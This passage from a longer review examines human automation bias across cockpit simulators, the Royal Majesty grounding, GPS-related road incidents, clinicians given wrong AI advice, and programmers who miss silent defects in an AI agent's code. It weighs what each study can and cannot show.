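Skitka also tested some obvious remedies in the same simulator, with 144 students. Half of the crews were single students and half were pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch for events, but only the pilot used the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot also worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

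Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. The first group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and the second was told that they had to. The third group also had to check every instruction, and was taught that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

Neither the second person, the "Verify" prompt nor the order to check significantly reduced errors of either kind. Crews who knew only that they could check obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, and crews ordered to check obeyed 3.31. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the average to 2.59, a third lower than with the usual training. The teaching had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 of six across the whole experiment.

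Training may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction still shows people where to look. If the aid announces that a gauge is in the red, the student knows which gauge to check and when. But the student can catch an event the aid misses only by continually scanning the whole screen while tracking the circle, and knowing that the aid can miss things does not make that easier.

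The remedies that failed may still have some benefit. With only 96 crews divided among so many combinations, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from a second person, and co-pilots who were doing arithmetic had little time to watch the gauges. Skitka counted only the two kinds of error, so the trained students may also have begun to reject correct instructions without the study recording it. Even after the most successful training, crews obeyed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

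### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

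The officers had checked the GPS at the start. The navigator tested the equipment before the ship left at noon on 9 June and found it in "perfect" condition. About half an hour later, he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the Coast Guard, the GPS failed about 52 minutes after departure, about 20 minutes after that comparison.

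The cable to the GPS antenna had come apart. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, whose software could not detect the switch. The autopilot therefore no longer corrected for wind and current, which gradually pushed the ship west-southwest of its route (NTSB, 1997).

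To guard against bad positions, the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart (NTSB, 1995). Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, neither position accounted for wind or current, so the two matched while the ship drifted away from both.

The officers' own checks often had the same weakness. Every hour they marked the ship's position on the chart, using the position from the GPS. The master, who commanded the ship, came to the bridge several times and looked at those marks and at a map on the radar screen, which showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track. The map also used the GPS position, so comparing it with the marks could not reveal a GPS error.

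Loran-C could have revealed the error, because it did not depend on the satellites or on dead reckoning. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to believe, because the ship had been drifting the other way for more than a day. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* estimates that it was about 15 miles off course that evening. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, testified that he did not normally use Loran-C to check the GPS.

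Both officers also had evidence from outside the ship. The master had asked the chief officer to look out for a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer detected an object on radar at the time, bearing and distance that the GPS position had led him to expect for the buoy, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. He told the master that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had not seen it, and the master did not ask whether he had.

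The next officer received stronger warnings. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light on the left side of the ship, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. When the master visited the bridge, nobody told him about the lights. He later asked about the next buoy, and the second officer twice said he had seen it, although he had not, according to Professional Mariner. Shortly before the ship struck, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. The second officer acknowledged that report too, and again took no action.

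Skitka's conclusion that people fail to look fits only part of this accident. Nobody made proper use of Loran-C, and the second officer set the radar to a six-mile range, too short to show the coast of Nantucket about 10 miles away. But the chief officer did look for the buoy, and mistook another object for it because the GPS had led him to expect it. The lookouts told the second officer what they could see, so he did not need to look himself. The official testimony does not establish whether he dismissed their reports or barely took them in, two of the causes that Manzey and colleagues distinguish.

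Having several people on the bridge did not help either, which is consistent with Skitka's results for pairs of students. The lookouts saw the lights but did not know the ship's planned position. The master knew roughly what the ship should be passing but never heard about the lights. The second officer had both pieces of information. Another person can catch an error only if they have different evidence and pass it on to someone who acts on it.

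The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system as part of the probable cause. The other parts were the cruise line's poor training, flaws in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. The NTSB (1997) also linked the officers' performance to the equipment's design and the displays' inefficient layout. Professional Mariner complained that the agency concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic navigation, such as confirming what a buoy is before reporting it.

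A single accident cannot settle this argument. The ship would probably have stayed off the shoal if the cable had held, if the autopilot had recognised dead reckoning, if an officer had plotted a Loran-C position, or if the second officer had investigated the red lights. Each of these failures can be called a cause, so an investigator who wants to blame either the machine or the crew can pick one that fits. The investigation does clearly show the order in which the checks failed, because the NTSB could compare the officers' testimony with the ship's real position.

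### News reports of drivers led astray

Few road accidents receive an investigation of that kind. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, asked several police departments and US safety agencies for records of accidents involving navigation devices and found that no authoritative collection existed. So they used a method from public health, searching a database of English-language news from 2010 onwards. After removing duplicates and general opinion pieces, they had reports of 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then classified each incident.

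Crashes made up 57% of the incidents. In another 20% the driver got stuck or stranded, and in 16% took a long detour. A group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up 715 kilometres away in a town called Plagne. Seven drivers went a long way on the wrong side of the road.

Contrary to the popular picture, many of these drivers were not obeying a plainly absurd instruction. The most common technological cause was missing or wrong information about a road, which played a part in 64 of the 120 incidents where the researchers could identify such a cause. The device might not have recorded that a road was unpaved, or that a bridge was too low for a lorry. One driver at night heard an instruction to turn right where a railway track ran directly beside the slip road to a motorway. The instruction was correct but too vague for that junction, and he turned onto the track. A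 train destroyed his car ten kilometres later, after he had jumped out.

Whether such a driver could have known better depends on what else he could see. A Belgian driver who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia had passed road signs in several languages, so she had plenty of evidence that the device was wrong. A Canadian couple in Nevada had much less. They chose the "shortest path" option, which led them onto a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days and the husband died. It is not clear that anything at the start of the road contradicted the route.

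Some of the deaths had nothing to do with following directions. Lin and colleagues found that distraction played a part in nearly half of the deadly incidents in their collection (21). In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The device distracted the driver, but the death is not evidence about deference because the driver wasn't relying on the device's judgement. Anyone using the total of 52 deaths to show how blindly people obey GPS would need to exclude cases like this one.

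The collection also cannot show how often drivers accept wrong directions. Suppose a phone sends 10,000 drivers towards a flooded road, and all but ten see the water and turn back. If newspapers report the ten who drive in, a researcher who searches the news will find ten people who trusted the phone too much. The researcher would find the same ten reports if the phone had sent only 20 drivers there and half of them had driven in. Skitka could calculate a rate because she had planted six wrong instructions and could count the students who ignored them.

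News reports do not show whether navigation devices make driving more dangerous. People got lost, took wrong turnings and looked away from the road to read maps before GPS existed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the devices have probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help, and newspapers do not report on drivers who would have got lost without one. Newspapers are also more likely to report deaths than minor accidents, which would exaggerate the share of fatal incidents. On the other hand, if a driver dies alone and nobody knows that he was following a device, the accident will be missing from the collection.

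Where the researchers could tell whether a driver in the collection was local, 78% were not. People use navigation more in unfamiliar places, as Lin and colleagues note. They also know less about the roads there, so they have fewer chances to notice that a route is wrong. The figure therefore doesn't show that people check less in unfamiliar places. One driver who ended up in a swamp said she did not know the area and had "just thought it was okay". A local driver might have trusted the phone just as much but avoided the swamp by remembering that it was there.

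The collection is more useful to people who design navigation devices. It shows that certain failures happen, and designers do not need to know their exact rate to record bridge heights or to stop sending ordinary cars down dirt roads after heavy rain. Lin and colleagues recommend both measures, and a clear warning when the "shortest" route crosses dangerous terrain. They argue that the general advice to pay attention to the road, which many devices display at the start of a journey, is of little use. With a warning about a particular junction, the driver at least knows when to look up.

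## Clinicians who are given wrong advice

Medical researchers can plant wrong advice in an experiment, as Skitka did in her simulator, and count how often clinicians follow it. But to work out whether a tool helps or harms overall, they have to know how well clinicians perform with right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

Suppose right advice raises a clinician's accuracy by G percentage points compared with no advice, and wrong advice lowers it by H. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the average effect is

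(1 − e) × G − e × H.

If G is how much right advice improves clinicians' performance compared with no advice, H is how much wrong advice worsens it, and e is the fraction of advice that is wrong, the tool does more good than harm as long as e is below G / (G + H). Some of the best-known experiments compare wrong advice only with right advice, without a comparison to no advice. They therefore measure G + H, which is more than the harm alone, and their results can't be used to work out how often a tool may be wrong before clinicians would do better without it.

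### Mammograms

Two studies by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, provide the evidence that detection software makes some mammogram readers worse. In the first, 20 readers looked at mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, along with the marks of a commercial program. The researchers chose cases so that the program had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly. They kept the set otherwise similar to those in an earlier trial so that readers would not notice how much worse the program was performing. On average, readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer.

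These cancers might have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same mammograms without marks to 19 other readers. This group recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those that the program had failed to mark. The researchers could not assign readers at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the gap. The software's net effect on finding cancer was negative, but it missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Alberdi and colleagues noted in 2009 that previous studies had found such software helpful or neutral on average.

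Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

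| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody in this study read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the gain from right suggestions and the loss from wrong ones (G + H), and the size of each depends on how well the radiologists would have done alone. If they had rated 70% correctly alone, right suggestions added about 10 points and wrong ones took away 50, so the tool would do more harm than good once more than 16% of its suggestions were wrong. If they had rated only 50% correctly, the tool could be wrong almost half the time before they were better off without it.

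In a smaller study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026 by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, ten readers judged 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the tool was wrong on 28 of the cases. It missed 14 cancers, and the readers' median detection rate for those fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The tool also wrongly flagged 14 healthy women, but the readers did better on these cases with AI, correctly clearing 39% of the women, up from 21% without it.

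The second result may be due to the suspicion score, from 0 to 100, that the tool gave each marked area, because a low score could have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the three marks scored 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly wanted a recall fell from six to two. But every reader worked alone first and with AI second, so they may have recalled fewer women the second time regardless of the AI, which would produce both results. Figures for the cases the tool got right would help to settle this, and are also needed to calculate the AI's net effect.

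On the cancers the tool missed, eye-tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with AI. This small reduction in searching hardly seems enough to explain a 32-point fall in detection. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it differently because the tool had not marked it.

### Language models with planted errors

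Detection software marks places on an image, whereas a large language model can write out a diagnosis and the reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice errors in such text. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and could use their usual reference sources.

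Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

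Those averages include three vignettes on which both groups had good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the entire difference came from the other three, and each wrong recommendation lowered the average score on its vignette by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors did not affect participants who didn't consult it, the average drop among those who did was about 40 points.

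This is again G + H, because both groups had AI. Some physicians given wrong advice may have done no worse than they would have alone, and only missed the help that the others received. The trial shows that wrong advice still affected physicians after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

Other trials have measured the gain from unaltered advice, and it is sometimes small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians GPT-4 in addition to the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This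 suggests that the physicians who had the model relied on it too little, although some may also have asked it poor questions.

### Labels that outlast the evidence

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied how physicians respond when they can see a tool's predictions fail over many patients, rather than seeing wrong advice once in a vignette. They recruited 105 people online for one experiment and 118 for another, all of whom said they were practising doctors.

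Each physician decided whether to give a drug of unknown effectiveness to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label.

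Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, so the wrong label meant about five fewer recoveries per physician. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

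The physicians were almost exactly right about the patients they treated less often, but wrong about the highly sensitive patients, whom they treated most. On average, they left only about three highly sensitive patients untreated, so they had little chance to see how such patients fared without the drug. They had more evidence about the labels themselves. The average physician treated 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and could have noticed that both groups recovered equally often.

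In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero. They may have been reporting how many treated patients recovered without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why the ratings were too high, but not why they differed by label.

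Vinas and colleagues call this a failure to learn from evidence, but they acknowledge that the behaviour could be sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the physicians in the study were not told whether anyone had tested this AI. The disease was also invented, so their clinical experience could not make them suspicious of the labels.

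It is also unclear how much the AI mattered. The researchers included no group without labels and no group with labels from a human expert. They had earlier found the same pattern in experiments with members of the public, without presenting the labels as coming from an AI. Physicians' belief that the AI was reliable made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. No group had correct labels, so the experiments did not measure any benefit from correct advice.

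### Anchoring and automation bias

Clinicians can also shift their judgement part of the way towards a tool's advice. Anchoring is people's tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive, such as a number. In experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's estimates moved towards a number even when it was irrelevant. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately from automation bias when their pathology experts estimated tumour cells alone and then with an AI.

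Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert's estimate moved from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. They measured anchoring by how far the final estimates moved towards the AI's number, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Suppose the true share is 30%, and an expert first estimates 30%, sees 10% from the AI and settles on 20%. That change counts under both measures. If the true share is 60%, and the expert goes from 60% to 50% after seeing 40%, the change counts only as anchoring. In both cases the expert has moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The two measures may therefore capture the same habit, and the researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias.

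Moving towards the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because that estimate is evidence, unlike an irrelevant number. The experts distinguished good advice from bad to some extent. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in their final estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Ideally, they would have given the worse estimates even less weight, but they had no certain way to recognise them.

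The study had no group that repeated the estimates without AI. Experts who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number, and some would have crossed the threshold the second time anyway. Some of the changes, harmful or helpful, may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The same problem affects the two weights. An expert whose first estimate was far off would probably have been closer on a second attempt, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate even without seeing it.

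### Gains and losses in the same study

A few studies have recorded both kinds of change with a working AI that made its own errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from medical texts. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and citations and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

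*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples both with and without AI, in random order. The diagnoses made with AI included many more corrections than new errors, and only 12 of the 32 new errors met the researchers' strict definition of adopting a wrong AI output.

| | Decisions with AI | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change per 100 decisions |
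|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 | +11.8 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 5,264 | 477 | 32 | +8.5 |
| Rosbach and colleagues, at the 25% threshold | 560 | 29 | 38 | −1.6 |

The last row includes only changes that brought an expert into line with the AI, which still made the estimates more accurate on average.

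Chanda and colleagues published the counts from the skin disease study, which makes a more detailed calculation possible. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer it gave. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have been right in 94%. They lost more than three times as many correct decisions through under-reliance as through over-reliance. They failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA when their own were wrong, and gave up 17 right answers of their own when CORA was wrong.

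The counts also imply that in six of the 23 harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the physician's correct first answer. Those physicians cannot have been deferring to its answer, though the cited texts may have confused them. Nobody reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from taking a second look.

Counting changes of mind misses cases where advice makes a physician surer of a wrong answer. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong from the start. If they had chosen the same wrong answer, CORA's advice may have made the physician more confident in it, but the results would show no change. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's recommendation reinforced pathologists' errors when it matched their own flawed estimate of tumour cells, which the researchers called false confirmation.

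### Experience and time pressure

Most studies find that experience protects clinicians to some degree. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow the suggestion. *What's the Difference?* cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect recommendations.

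Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on diagnosis with AI, reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat it as part of the evidence. That might explain why the physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues, who had practised for more than ten years on average, did no better than members of the public had. The disease was invented for the experiment, so the physicians had no experience with it.

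Experienced clinicians may also reject more good advice. Among the pathology experts, the weight given to the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, but this measure did not separate good advice from bad. Only two of the 28 had worked for less than five years, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Beginners also have more to gain from AI. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that medical students benefited most from AI where their own diagnoses had been weakest, but did not seem to reliably tell its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

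Findings on time pressure conflict. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful changes were equally frequent, at 19 of 280 decisions in each condition, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers did not test that difference statistically because there were so few cases. In the experiment on false confirmation, however, time pressure weakened the effect. Outside medicine, Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

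The experts relied more on the AI when rushed, but it also reduced their average error more, although the difference in reduction was not statistically significant. Without AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples still waiting.

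### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations often make bad advice more persuasive to clinicians, even though flawed reasoning should be easier to criticise than a bare answer. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, half of whom saw an explanation with the AI's decision. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased advice made these clinicians less accurate and that the visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

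Citations seem to have much the same effect. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The researchers point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without proving the answer.

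However, the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so their belief in the answer may also have influenced their ratings. Someone already inclined to believe the answer would be quicker to find support for it in the text. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to pair right and wrong answers with good and bad citations at random, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

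Warnings about particular cases have better evidence than general explanations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each worked on six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating (red, amber or green) of its accuracy on each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

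The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but it also gave the physicians new information. The rating for each case was the average from three other language models of different families, so a low rating amounted to a second opinion against ChatGPT. The physicians may have done better because the light made them think, or because it showed them which advice to reject. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A hospital could expect a similar benefit only if the other models tended to give low ratings to ChatGPT's real mistakes, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

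### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to make clinicians record their own answer first, so they can compare it with the AI's. The physicians who used CORA did this for every question, and still abandoned 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. In the older mammography studies, researchers told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the program's marks, and the readers still missed more cancers than the group without marks. That instruction is weaker than requiring a written answer, because nobody can tell whether a reader followed it.

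Neither study shows whether deciding first reduces the harm, because neither compared it with seeing the advice first. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did compare the two. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, physicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. That result concerns diagnosis overall. Deciding first could protect physicians from wrong advice and still leave the average unchanged if it also made them reject more right advice. People may be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have committed to it, which could be one reason physicians turned down 61 of CORA's 171 useful corrections, although no study described here has tested this.

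### Vignettes and patients

Researchers plant far more errors than a usable tool would make so that they can observe enough of them without recruiting many more participants. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases in the main part of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and in 50% of cases in both trials by Qazi and colleagues. The average losses in these studies therefore cannot apply to ordinary practice. If a wrong recommendation lowers performance by 28 points, as in the calculation above, a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases lowers it by 1.4 points on average compared with one that is always right.

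That estimate assumes that clinicians would respond to each error in the same way when errors are rare, but they might do worse. In the life-support simulator, people who had seen the aid fail were more likely to check it. A physician who gets three bad recommendations in six cases has a similar warning, which a radiologist whose software has been right for months lacks.

Written cases also remove much of what a doctor would use to catch an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from fixed vignettes or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat an examination or wait a day to see whether the symptoms change. But the doctor may also be tired and have a full waiting room, and the relevant facts are harder to find when nobody has written them down.

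The patients in these experiments were fictitious, so a misdiagnosis hurt nobody and the physicians would not have to justify it. Real responsibility could make doctors check more carefully, or it could make them follow the tool if they expect overruling a recorded AI warning to be harder to defend than agreeing with it. These experiments cannot show which is more common.

Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors saw a chatbot's assessments before the consultation. A classification program did hardly better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers also found no significant differences between the groups in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors do not seem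 to have copied the chatbot wholesale. But these comparisons would not detect copying where a doctor would have reached the same conclusion anyway, and they could miss a few harmful cases among many ordinary ones. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the trial does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong one.

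## Programmers and other users who accept wrong AI answers

Programmers can often test an AI's answer before anyone depends on it, whereas a driver learns whether a route is good by driving it, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. For example, a programmer who asks an AI for a function that adds up a customer's bill can check it on a few sample bills within seconds. Many teams keep hundreds of such tests and run them automatically every time the code changes.

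Tests only cover the cases someone thought to try. Suppose an AI writes a login page that accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones. The page passes tests for both, but it may still let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code into the password box. Ordinary users never type such things, so the flaw can stay hidden for years. Tests are even less help with poor design, because code can give the right answers even if nobody will be able to modify it a year later.

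In the cockpit experiment, students could see the aid's errors by glancing at a gauge, so those who accepted an error usually hadn't looked. A programmer, however, can read the AI's code, run every available test and still accept a fault. That counts as over-reliance only if the programmer could reasonably have thought of a better test.

### From suggested lines to whole changes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes how programming has moved from assistants that suggest code, which the programmer can accept, edit or reject, to agents that carry out a whole task. Programmers usually have some idea of what should come next, so they can compare a suggested line with it. When an agent returns a finished change to five files, they may have no solution of their own to compare it with, just as a driver who types in an address and sets off may have no route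 in mind.

Programmers also have much more code to read. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa cautions that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if people there spent the same total time reading code as before, each line would get an eighth as much time.

Agents also run commands, install software and open files, often after asking for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code, so even someone who reads every line can miss them. Researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully are equally careful about the actions they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which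 people who keep receiving permission requests stop paying close attention to them.

### Early evidence on insecure code

In an experiment that Neil Perry and colleagues published in 2023, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Because the comparison group had no assistant, the experiment measured the net effect of having one, which many of the medical experiments did not. But the assistant is now several generations old, so the result does not show whether people write less secure code with current tools. The misplaced confidence may persist even as the tools improve, because someone who does not know what an attack looks like will have trouble spotting a weakness, however good the AI is on average.

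*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. The article treats this as a sign that people accept suggestions too easily. The result could equally mean that developers use suggestions as rough drafts and correct them later, in which case the number of accepted suggestions exaggerates how much they defer to the AI.

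### What people miss in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in an agent's work to see whether people would find them. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. On two tasks the agent's code was correct. On two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. On the other two it contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. Participants had to get the code to pass the checks before moving on, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

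In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges. The code had a silent defect: it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far the checking got each time, which shows where the other 43 went wrong:

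| What the participant did | Silent defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, the programmers never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. Similarly, in the life-support simulator, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. But the simulator operators had a fixed set of readings to open, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong and devise a test for it. Nearly all the programmers did some extra checking, so carelessness is at most part of the explanation.

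Skill seems to matter, as one would expect if the hard part is inventing the test. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants rarely knew they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the tasks where they left a silent defect in the code. Time spent was a better guide than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they did not. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone on the repair itself, so the difference does not show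 that five more minutes of reading would have helped those who missed the defect.

The experiment had no group that wrote the code by hand. Some participants might have forgotten about refunds in their own code too, so the results do not show whether the agent made the finished programs worse. The stakes were also low. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more when the consequences were serious, which is sensible under the rule for when checking is worthwhile.

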